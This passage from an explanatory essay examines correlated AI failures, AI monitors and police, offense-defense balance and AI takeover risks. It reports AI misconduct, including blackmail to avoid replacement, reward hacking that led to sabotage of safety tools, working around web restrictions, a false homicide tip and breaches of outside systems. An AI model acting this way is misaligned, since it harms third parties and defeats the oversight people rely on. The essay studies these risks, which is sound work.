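In the second story, some systems come to seek influence for its own sake. Performing well in training is a good way to gain influence, so an influence-seeking system can score as highly as an honest one. Christiano says he doesn't know how common such systems would be. These systems make themselves useful until society could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure". Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack disrupts a few automated systems, their failures disrupt others, and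 the influence-seeking systems no longer gain anything by cooperating. He calls this "going out with a bang", though it could also happen without violence, for example if an army ignored a general's order.

People might get little warning. Christiano points out that if they deal with every small failure promptly, they may never see a medium-sized failure before one they can't recover from.

Neither story depends on people having bad intentions. The first requires only mildly misaligned AI, which pursues a measure slightly different from what people wanted. The second could start with malfunctions, because systems often fail in conditions that differ from their training. But the damage would be permanent only if the systems were seriously misaligned. Otherwise, it would be a terrible blackout from which people could rebuild. The post is vague about how much AI would have to control before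 recovery became impossible, so the second story is hard to test against any real economy.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Engineers often protect against failure by using several safeguards, so that if one fails, another still works. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that this approach to AI safety works only to the extent that the techniques fail under different conditions. If they all fail under the same conditions, several are no better than one.

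Suppose a waterworks uses five AI systems to check the chlorine dose before water goes out to a city. Each misses a dangerous dose 5 percent of the time, and any one of them can stop the release. If they fail independently, the chance that all five miss the same dangerous dose is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0000003,

or about 3 in 10 million. Now suppose all five run on the same underlying model, and in 1 percent of cases something confuses that model, such as a new supplier's way of labelling concentrations. The chance that they all fail becomes

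0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0000003 ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 in 100. That is roughly 32,000 times as high.

Testing the systems one at a time would hardly reveal this, because each would miss about 5 or 6 percent of dangerous doses, much as before. Only tests of all five on the same cases would show that the misses coincide. Adding a sixth check would make a joint failure twenty times less likely if the check were independent, but if it were built on the same model, the chance would stay at about 1 in 100.

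The shared cause doesn't have to disable every system. If it only raised each system's chance of failing to 50 percent, all five would fail about 3 times in 10,000, still a thousand times the independent figure. The 1 percent is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real number for any city's safeguards. The systems could fail together even without misaligned AI or malicious people.

### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

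Researchers have measured how often language models give the same wrong answer, which is easier than measuring whether AI systems would fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced 33 percent. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

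Using models from different companies reduced shared errors only slightly. After allowing for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies on the first set, and 7 points more often on the second. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may be ones that other models also make.

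Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so some of the shared rejections were correct. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejected could expect a much lower chance of an interview at the other 19 firms than if those firms had judged applicants independently.

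Forecasting shows a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found between 0.1 and 0.3. A standard formula converts such a correlation into a number of independent opinions. If N forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

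N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. For Spiro's three models, that is about 1.2. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) applies the same idea to copies of a single model, and finds that ten of them are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The ten copies trading together were right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than one copy working alone.

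Part of Spiro's correlation comes from how he calculated it. He defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models were scored against the same outcomes. Forecasters who answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any insight or prejudice. He also found no clear sign that human forecasters had picked up the models' errors since ChatGPT appeared, although his test was too weak to rule it out.

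Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise a more general doubt. They reanalysed Kim and colleagues' exam data, this time allowing for some questions being harder than others. Much of the apparent similarity between models disappeared, and some of it reversed. But the method also found no similarity when they looked only at OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, because it treated every question that all of those models got wrong as a hard one. The similarity reappeared when they added more varied models. They can't say whether the models' agreement comes from similarity between the models or from the difficulty of the questions, and they prove that a flexible enough account of the questions can make any pattern of agreement look like independence.

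If all five checks fail because the case was hard, the water is just as dangerous as if they had failed because the models were too alike, and the difficulty of the case is itself a shared cause. But the remedy depends on the explanation. If the models are too alike, the waterworks should buy more varied ones. If some cases are hard for every model, it needs another kind of check that can handle those cases, which might be a chemist with a test kit.

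### How one fault reaches many systems

Evidence of misbehaviour bears more directly than wrong exam answers on whether models would share bad goals. The simplest way for many systems to start misbehaving together is through an update to the model they share. In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. This single decision changed the model for all of those users, who had no common employer or government. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The new version had done well in automated tests, although some expert testers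 had felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

A small amount of bad training can also have wide effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave malicious or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant it was, as well as how to write insecure code.

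Developers might never train on such data deliberately, but ordinary training can go wrong in a similar way. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes an Anthropic experiment from November 2025 that used real coding environments from Claude's training. A model that learned to cheat on the coding tasks also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to. If a developer missed such a fault before release, every customer would receive the faulty model.

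Faults can even pass from model to model through data that looks harmless. Companies often train new models on text that older models wrote. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers alone. It named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the training. Misaligned tendencies spread the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. But the effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different base models. The finding is therefore worrying for the many products that share one base model, but mildly reassuring for products that don't.

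Competing companies still share one large source of data, the internet. In 2025 tests set in a fictional company, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. The Jerusalem Post reports misconduct in up to 96 percent of the scenarios and similar behaviour in other companies' models. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic now believes the behaviour originally came from online text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. If that is right, rival developers gave their models the same fault without copying from each other.

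### Unintended actions on real websites

Most of these results come from experiments, but Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude acted on real websites in ways that nobody intended. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most of the cases were of a type the company calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and gets around the obstacle instead of stopping.

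The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It claimed to have seen someone matching the description in the area, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

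The website marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, and the police called the delay unacceptable. For correlated failure, the delay is more worrying than the tip, because a fault that nobody notices in one copy of a model stays in all the others, and a company can deploy a great many copies in that time.

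Anthropic had also been slow to find some more serious cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. All four had a shared cause. The same outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration mistake connected the models to the open internet after they had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one incident from January, which the company found in August. It then searched 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. One person reading a transcript a minute would need more than 75 working years to get through that many. This is already a small version of the world in Christiano's talk, where AI does most of the checking.

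The mistake in the setup was enough to cause all four failures without a common plan, and the incidents don't resemble a revolt. Anthropic found that each involved a single copy of Claude, which kept to its assigned exercise, did not try to coordinate with other agents and never hid what it had done.

### Reasons to expect separate failures

Even identical copies don't always misbehave together. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a hacking exercise that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, gave to Claude Mythos 5. The model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, but not in the other 34. If a city relied on a thousand copies with that failure rate, about 200 would misbehave and the other 800 would work normally. Those 200 could still cause a disaster in a power grid, where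 a few failures can bring down the rest.

Models from different developers also have different weaknesses. *DeepSight* (2026) compared 14 models on nine kinds of severe risk. No model came first on more than two, and eight different models led on at least one. An attack or unusual situation that defeats one company's model may therefore not defeat another's. These results are limited evidence of that, because models with different average scores can still fail on the same hardest cases. Variety also protects an individual customer only if that customer uses several models. Five hospitals with five different suppliers are unlikely to all fail at once, but each still depends on one model.

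Good behaviour can spread through training too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models then almost completely stopped misbehaving on a test in which they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Stories about AI behaving well also helped, as did documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score, but the improvement didn't carry over to separate audits. This suggests that teaching models the reasons for good behaviour works better than correcting bad acts one at a time.

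If good behaviour does generalise, using many copies of one model is partly an advantage, because a developer who gets the training right gets it right for every copy. Similarity raises both the chance that all the copies fail together and the chance that none fail. Whether this is better than using more varied models depends on whether people could recover if every copy failed at once.

### The checkpoints argument

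Some critics think people would have many chances to step in before that day came. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues considered how one species has driven another to extinction: by competing for the same resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing the environment. They argue that AI fits none of these. AI doesn't compete with people, because people supply its electricity and chips. Human workers also mine the metals, lay the cables and maintain the power stations, so an intelligent system would want to keep them alive, just as people want to keep plants that make oxygen.

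An AI could do without people only if the whole supply chain, from mines to data centres, were automated. Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time because robots improve more slowly than software. Each major step towards that automation would be a checkpoint where people could stop and reconsider. Any proposal to let AI control weapons of mass destruction would be another checkpoint, and Richards and colleagues think people should do everything they can to prevent AI from gaining that control.

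Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restate this as a formal argument. It holds that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints, including the decisions to build it and to give it access to weapons, and the full automation of the economy. Because people can intervene at each checkpoint, the argument concludes, they can prevent the catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would hold, since a superintelligence could earn money, manipulate people and hack into whatever it needed. They find the earliest checkpoint more promising, but it works only if people recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, no leading lab joined.

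Much of this reply fails if AI is only modestly better than people. A system that can't outwit every security team might fail to hack into a missile base, so the later checkpoints should hold better against it than against a superintelligence. But Swoboda and colleagues warn that deeply embedded AI would be disruptive to shut down. This disruption doesn't require superintelligence, because people are the ones embedding AI in power grids and banks.

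For now, the checkpoints argument is largely sound. People still dig the ore, build the power stations and repair the cables, and AI would soon stop working without them. Broad deployment weakens the argument because it partly consists of handing those industries over to AI. Richards and colleagues concede that if all of this work were automated, a superintelligent AI might decide that people were superfluous. That level of automation could come about without anyone deciding to automate the whole economy, through separate purchases such as a port's scheduling system or a mine's driverless trucks, none of which seems like the point at which to stop.

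Reversing widespread deployment could be harder than pausing it. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said "the ship has sailed" once people have delegated their work to about 100 billion AI employees. By then AIs would be doing nearly everything, and he expects they wouldn't want people to undo the change. This assumes the AIs have their own preferences about it. Loyal systems would help with the reversal, although the people who profited from them might object.

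AI's dependence on human labour also gives people only limited protection. It gives an AI a reason to keep electricians alive, but no reason to let them decide how the country is run. Many rulers have relied on the work of people who had no say in government. Workers could use this dependence against AI only by stopping work together, and for that they would have to know what was happening and be able to organise. That would be very hard if their news, phones and wages all came through the systems they wanted to stop.

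## Whether AI police and AI defenders would keep dangerous AI in check

Christiano expects AI to do most of the policing of other AI, and he worries about what would happen if all of it failed at once. Yann LeCun thinks a similar arrangement would keep people safe. He defended the idea in 2019, as Facebook's chief AI scientist, in a long public argument with other leading researchers.

### The 2019 debate

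LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that people shouldn't fear the Terminator, because intelligence doesn't come with a drive to dominate. LeCun gave the example of orangutans, which are clever but solitary and don't seem interested in dominating anyone.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, replied with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way, and the robot can press a button that disables that person. Pressing the button raises its chance of delivering the coffee from 99 to 100 percent, so the robot presses it, even though nobody gave it hatred or a survival instinct.

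LeCun answered that nobody would be foolish enough to give a powerful machine such a bare goal. Designers would add safeguards, and they would correct the goal whenever it had bad effects, much as legislators amend laws. If that failed, people could build a second machine solely to neutralise the first. LeCun said the second machine would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He compared these defenders to police rather than soldiers, with a "jurisdiction" that covered AI systems and not humans.

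Zador also proposed protector robots that would be at least as well armed as the robots they guarded against. Russell called this "frankly terrifying". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who was moderating the discussion, took Russell to mean that the protectors would carry weapons and might have the wrong goals too.

Giving the police authority only over AI answers part of that worry. But that limit would be hard to keep once AI runs much of the economy, because shutting down the AI that schedules a city's trams, for example, would also stop the trams. A rogue AI could also pay people to guard its servers, and police with no authority over humans couldn't get past them.

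Bengio suggested that the two sides might differ mainly in how much risk they would accept. Perhaps a 99.9 percent chance of giving AI the right goals was enough for LeCun and Zador but not for Russell.

### What the police would need

LeCun's plan relies on four assumptions:

- The defenders outnumber the dangerous systems, or at least match their computing power.
- A system built only for defense can beat a more general one.
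- The defenders stay loyal.
- Stopping an attack isn't much harder than carrying one out.

The assumption about numbers looks reasonable, since companies that don't want to destroy anything own most of the world's AI chips. Some supporters of open-weight models extend it to individuals, arguing that if everyone had a powerful AI, the good ones would win because most people are good. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio objects that an AI can behave badly even if its owner means well. He also doubts that the majority would necessarily win, because attackers can choose a method that is hard to defend against.

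AI defenders may also be missing where they are needed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that predictions that defense will win assume organisations will invest in it. Leading technology companies probably will, but a town waterworks with old software and one part-time technician may not, and it gets little help from the thousands of AI defenders at a nearby bank.

A low capability ceiling would rule out an AI that outwits everybody, but it would also take away another of the defenders' advantages. Defenders often have better models than criminals, who get each generation later. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that this lead may disappear as a field approaches the limit of performance. In the frozen world, criminals would eventually have the same model as the police. The police could still run more copies, but the result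 would depend much more on whether the technology itself favors attack or defense.

Police and private defenders also have to obey the law. A security company can defend its client's servers, but it can't break into someone else's to delete a rogue AI. A police force can usually act only after somebody has broken a law, and only in its own country. If the rogue AI is running on a server abroad, an attack on it could start a war. The rogue AI can steal money and hack into new machines. Lawful defenders have public funds, court orders and the cooperation of most server owners, which a rogue AI lacks. But some owners might not believe that their AI was dangerous, and a few might want it to take over.

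The case for specialists is stronger. In *To defend against malicious AI*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Nouri (2025) calls for a "digital immune system" of models that learn what normal activity looks like and react to departures from it. Banks already use such models to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds, and email providers use them to catch phishing. These successes show that a narrow system can be enough when the crime looks different from ordinary activity, but they are weaker evidence that it would catch an intruder that studies the defences and keeps its own behaviour ordinary. Recent software security work is also evidence against LeCun's claim that specialists always win, because general-purpose models such as Claude do much of the most impressive work there.

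Making AI guards more capable can make it harder to ensure their loyalty. A fraud filter that only scores payments can't join a revolt, but a guard that can track another AI's unfamiliar plot would have to understand plots well enough to take part in one. Developers would probably also build that guard from the same kind of model as the systems it watches, with the same faults.

LeCun suggested that AI could also supervise the goals of other AI, as in the technique where one network produces fake images and another, the discriminator, learns to spot them. Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased, and that training the first network against a fixed discriminator doesn't work because the network settles on a narrow range of outputs. A dangerous AI trained against a fixed guard might likewise settle on whatever the guard misses. The guards would therefore have to keep learning, and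 somebody would have to check what they learned.

### How the offense-defense balance works

The last assumption concerns the offense-defense balance, which scholars of war have often expressed as a ratio. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, object that this treats the ratio as fixed, as if $6 million would then be just enough to beat $2 million. They measure the balance separately at each level of defensive spending:

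balance = D ÷ A,

where D is what the defender spends and A is the least the attacker can spend and still expect a chosen degree of success. A higher number means an easier attack. In the example it is one third, but it could rise or fall if both budgets doubled.

People often say that offense has a natural advantage because the defender has to protect every weak point and the attacker needs only one. Suppose a power company has 1,000 weak points, and its defenses keep each one secure 99.9 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one is open at a given moment is

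1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63,

or 63 percent. If the company raises the figure for each point to 99.99 percent, the chance falls to about 10 percent. But going from 90 to 99 percent would have achieved almost nothing, because at 99 percent at least one point is still virtually certain to be open. A defender can therefore spend heavily for years without seeing much benefit, and then see a great deal.

An open point doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because the attacker has to find it in time and may then meet another barrier. But as with the five checks at the waterworks, extra barriers add little protection if a single fault can open them all.

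Garfinkel and Dafoe found a similar pattern in a simple model of hacking. Attackers look for "zero days", which are software flaws that the defenders don't know about. Say a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, and each side's finds are random. If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the expected number left for the attacker is

A × (1 − D ÷ N).

The table shows the result for a program with 1,000 flaws when both sides are equally good at finding them.

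| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows about |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 |
| 100 | 90 |
| 500 | 250 |
| 900 | 90 |
| 990 | about 10 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so better tools mostly help the attacker. When both find nearly all of them, hardly any are known only to the attacker. An AI that makes both sides ten times better at finding flaws could therefore raise the number known only to the attacker from 10 to 90, or cut it from 90 to zero, depending on how good the two sides were before.

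Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they find it in ground invasions too. A small army can't hold a whole border, so an invader can gather its troops opposite a gap. With much larger armies on both sides, the defender can fill the entire front, and troops behind cover usually beat an equal number advancing on them. France's Maginot Line left the Belgian border uncovered, apparently in part because of cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both sides had spent twice as much.

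For the pattern to hold, the defender must be able to cover every route of attack and must win wherever its coverage is complete. Missile defense probably fails this test. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 80 percent of the time, then on average two missiles out of ten will hit, or 200 out of a thousand. More spending on both sides makes things worse for the ship, because it can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. Drones can hover and coordinate, so a large enough defensive swarm might form such a wall, though Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

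*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a later model with a less hopeful result for defenders that use AI. It compares the effect of an extra unit of offensive AI with that of an extra unit of defensive AI, and the defender has the advantage when the defensive unit has the larger effect. In the model, offensive AI both strengthens attacks and erodes the defender's AI. Without defensive AI there is nothing to erode, but the attacker gains more from erosion as the defender invests more, so a defender that starts with an advantage can lose it as its own investment grows.

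The two models give different results partly because they describe different kinds of defense. Once a programmer repairs a flaw, an attacker can't persuade the program to restore it, but an AI guard has to judge each new case, and an attacker can learn to fool it. A company that spends its whole security budget on AI guards may therefore get less protection than it expected, while spending the same money on repairs could bring it closer to the bottom of the table.

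Defenders can sometimes deter attackers by making attacks unprofitable, even if attacks remain possible. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models a profit-seeking attacker. As the defender spends more, the attacker at first spends more too, then cuts back, and gives up once the defender's spending reaches what the paper calls the Price of Deterrence. This should work on ordinary thieves, but it would work less well on a government that wanted to turn off a rival's electricity or an AI trying to escape deletion, since neither would stop just because the attack lost money.

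*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that deciding which side is ahead probably isn't very useful, because "offense-defense balance" has so many meanings, and that the goal should be to push the balance towards defense regardless. That is sensible advice for software, but between countries a small push might backfire. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because peace then requires huge armies and any war is large. When offense has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short. If offense starts with a large advantage, better defenses could therefore leave two hostile states worse off before making either of them safe.

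### Defense without trusted defenders

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to shift the balance toward defense by speeding up technologies that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying, without making any central authority more powerful. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls this approach "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

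Buterin thinks the two aims support each other. In his view, when attacking is easy, people live in constant danger until someone offers to protect them and then stays in power permanently, so making defense easier reduces the need for a protector. LeCun's AI police could create the same problem even if they never malfunctioned, because a force able to defeat every dangerous AI could also defeat every rival of whoever commanded it. Buterin's defenses are meant to work "without assuming that 'the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge'". An air filter, for example, removes a virus regardless of who released it, and nobody can use the filter to suppress political opponents.

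The objection he found most persuasive came from people worried about AI safety, who told him that his plan would be fine if powerful AI were fifty years away, but that it might be only a few years away, which is too soon to rebuild the world's defenses. He accepts that something more may be necessary. He suggests, among other things, making companies legally liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. The owner of a badly secured data centre would then have a reason to secure it, even if the owner had nothing to do with the AI. Liability could lead some organisations to spend money on defense that they would never spend voluntarily, though an owner would go bankrupt before paying for much of the damage from a catastrophe.

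If liability weren't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips could need weekly approval from several international bodies to keep running, and those bodies could only approve all the chips together. The cut would give people time to prepare, but widespread deployment could make it hard to carry out, because hospitals and power companies might depend on the same chips by then.

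He also thinks armed forces are the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligent AI, and notes that governments usually exempt their own armies from safety rules. His liability rule wouldn't stop a general, but better-protected power grids would give the general fewer easy targets.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Computer security is the best place to test these ideas, because AI is already very good at it and both attackers and defenders use it. Nouri gives an example from each side. During safety tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 broke into several computers without help. In a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found and repaired software flaws automatically.

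Counting security flaws doesn't show whether attackers or defenders are gaining. Suppose AI doubles the number of flaws that researchers record in a year from 50,000 to 100,000, and attackers exploit 1 percent of them in both years. Attackers then use 1,000 flaws instead of 500, but defenders also learn of 50,000 more flaws, some of which attackers might otherwise have found first.

A rising count would suggest that software was still far from the bottom of the table, because the number of new discoveries should fall once defenders have found most of the flaws. The simple model also leaves out the flaws that programmers keep adding, and AI now helps them write much more code. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defense to win clearly only if defenders can find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear.

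Similarity between models may help here, even though models that make the same mistakes are dangerous as guards. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the defender gains if both sides tend to discover the same flaws, because the defender then fixes the ones the attacker was going to use. Models that find the same flaws would therefore be useful to whoever ran them first.

The simple model also assumes that every flaw found gets fixed. Large companies with paid security staff can fix nearly all the flaws they find, but small groups of volunteers maintain much of the world's software. If AI sent such volunteers 5,000 reports of flaws and they had time to fix only 200, they would fix 4 percent.

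In the model, it matters a great deal whether defenders fix the flaws they find. Suppose both sides find 900 of a program's 1,000 flaws. If the defender fixes all 900, the attacker has 90 left to use. If the defender fixes only 4 percent of them, the attacker has about 870. At that rate, better AI for finding flaws would help attackers far more than defenders, even though both sides had the same AI.

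AI can help with the repairs too, as the DARPA competition showed, and it could help rule out whole classes of flaws in advance. Experts can show that a piece of software has some security property with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Such proofs have traditionally taken years, and the one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI that could write these proofs quickly would make them practical for far more software.

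A proof covers only the property someone wrote down. A program proven not to crash from memory errors may still have any other kind of error, and the proof won't stop an employee from giving away a password. But within those limits, it doesn't matter whether the AI that wrote the proof was loyal, because a separate program checks every step. People only have to trust the checker and make sure the stated property is the one they care about. This comes close to the kind of defense Buterin wants.

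### Hijacked guards

A defender's own AI can also become a weak point. Suppose a bank gives an AI tool access to its payment systems to block fraudulent transfers. If thieves find a way to make the tool follow their instructions, they can have it approve those transfers instead.

A dishonest employee could do the same, but the thieves would have to find and bribe one at every bank they wanted to rob. If many banks used the same tool, a trick that worked on one would probably work on the others.

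This danger requires people with bad intentions, but not misaligned AI or a superhuman attacker. The thieves only have to exploit a tool that already has access to the bank's systems. Security software needs more access than most programs so that it can inspect machines, and it needs authority to act so that it can stop attacks. Hijacked security software could therefore do more damage than a hijacked assistant that only drafts emails.

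Nouri acknowledges this problem in his plan. He wants defensive AI to go through the same scrutiny as any other national security asset, including staged attacks and checks on its suppliers. That would help large organisations most, because a small utility that buys defensive AI because it can't afford security staff probably can't afford to test it either.

### Why biology is harder

Bengio's main example of an attack that might defeat good AIs even if they were the majority is a biological weapon. An attacker could prepare it in secret and release it all at once, before defenders had begun looking for a cure. Armies have mostly avoided such weapons because they can't be sure of protecting their own side. An AI whose goal was to kill everyone wouldn't have that reason to avoid them.

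A software company can send a repair to a billion computers overnight, but a vaccine has to go through trials and factories and then reach people one at a time. AI could shorten the design stage but leave the rest nearly as slow as before. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* adds that even a very good model might struggle to find a cure for a pathogen that a somewhat weaker model had designed. If so, giving defenders the better AI wouldn't be enough.

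The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. The report also warns that research meant for defense can speed up offense. But attackers have to run experiments too, and the real-world delays that Narayanan and Kapoor expect for new drugs should slow anyone developing a new weapon. A rogue AI that was only modestly superhuman might need a laboratory, staff and several failed attempts, each of which would give police a chance to notice.

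The most promising defenses are in place before an attack. Nouri wants DNA synthesis companies to use AI to check every order for dangerous sequences, though even one company that doesn't check would leave a gap. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 in a city where most buildings already filter their air. In his story, cheap testers can detect the new virus within a day of scientists publishing its sequence, and the outbreak dies out although only 60 percent of people follow the basic precautions. The story is fictional and assumes years of building work, but those filters would work against a virus that nobody had predicted.

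Biology also limits how much defenses in other fields can achieve. If AI made every computer secure, an attacker who wanted to kill millions of people could still use a pathogen. If an attack in one field would be enough to cause takeover or extinction, strong defenses in other fields can't make up for a weak defense in that one.

### When more defenders make people safer

A useful test of a defensive use of AI is what would happen if the AI turned out to be disloyal or somebody hijacked it. Software flaws that people had already repaired would stay repaired, and checked proofs would remain valid. An AI that searches for flaws could hide some of them or pass them to an ally, but other people can search the same code with a different model. Using AI very widely for this work should reduce the danger, as long as people repair the flaws and don't just publish longer lists of them.

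Guards that can disconnect machines, freeze accounts or delete other programs are riskier, because an attacker who takes one over gains those powers. The calculation about weak points applies to them too. If a company runs 1,000 AI guards and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being taken over in a given year, there is a 63 percent chance that an attacker gets control of at least one. The company loses only one machine if each guard is limited to a single machine, but it can lose the whole network if every guard has access to all of it, and adding more guards makes that more likely.

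An AI guard can also do harm when there is no attack and no AI or person has bad intentions. Suppose 4,000 hospitals each have 5,000 devices, and an AI guard checks every device once a day. If it wrongly raises the alarm once in a million checks, that makes 20 false alarms a day. If the guard only alerts staff, these cause 20 unnecessary phone calls, but if it disconnects suspicious devices by itself, it switches off 20 working machines, some of which may be keeping patients alive.

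Hospitals might still be right to accept it. Some attacks spread faster than staff can respond, and twenty wrong disconnections may do less harm than one successful attack on every hospital. The hospitals would be much safer if nurses could reconnect a device by hand and the guard could disconnect only a few at a time. Those limits would also slow the guard in a real attack, so a hospital that had just suffered one would be tempted to remove them.

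## What changes when AI replaces soldiers and police officers

Yann LeCun's AI police would have had authority only over other AI. Governments could also give AI authority over people, by letting it fly drones, guard checkpoints and eventually do most of the jobs that armed humans do now. Even if nobody hijacked this AI and it did exactly what its controllers intended, it would remove an old obstacle to tyranny. Rulers have always needed many people to use force for them, and those people can refuse.

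### The people a ruler needs

A president who wants to close parliament needs people to drive the trucks, hold the television station, arrest the opposition and stay in position while a crowd gathers outside. These people may have relatives in the crowd, and they don't want to end up on the losing side.

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home and declared a state of emergency. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, held out in the parliament building in Moscow with thousands of supporters around it. The plotters included the heads of the army, the police and the KGB. But officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the building, and the coup collapsed the next day.

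But refusing orders protects people only if refusal spreads faster than the ruler can replace those who refuse. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. A military court sent him to prison for five years. His army went in under another commander, and the troops killed at least hundreds of people.

Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, any of whom can wreck it by refusing, and each has a 10 percent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is

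0.9^20 ≈ 0.12,

or 12 percent. If 20 copies of one AI model replace them, and there is a 10 percent chance that the model's training makes it refuse, the chance that all 20 obey rises to 90 percent. Real commanders don't decide independently, because they watch each other and tend to join whichever side seems to be winning. But the ruler can't be sure in advance what they will do, and that uncertainty probably deters many coups that nobody ever hears about. With AI, the ruler could find out beforehand.

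This danger requires a person with bad intentions, but it doesn't require misaligned or even superhuman AI. A robot guarding a door only has to do it about as well as the soldier it replaced. The mechanics who repair the robots and the engineers who run the power stations could still refuse to work, but they would be defying people who already had all the weapons.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

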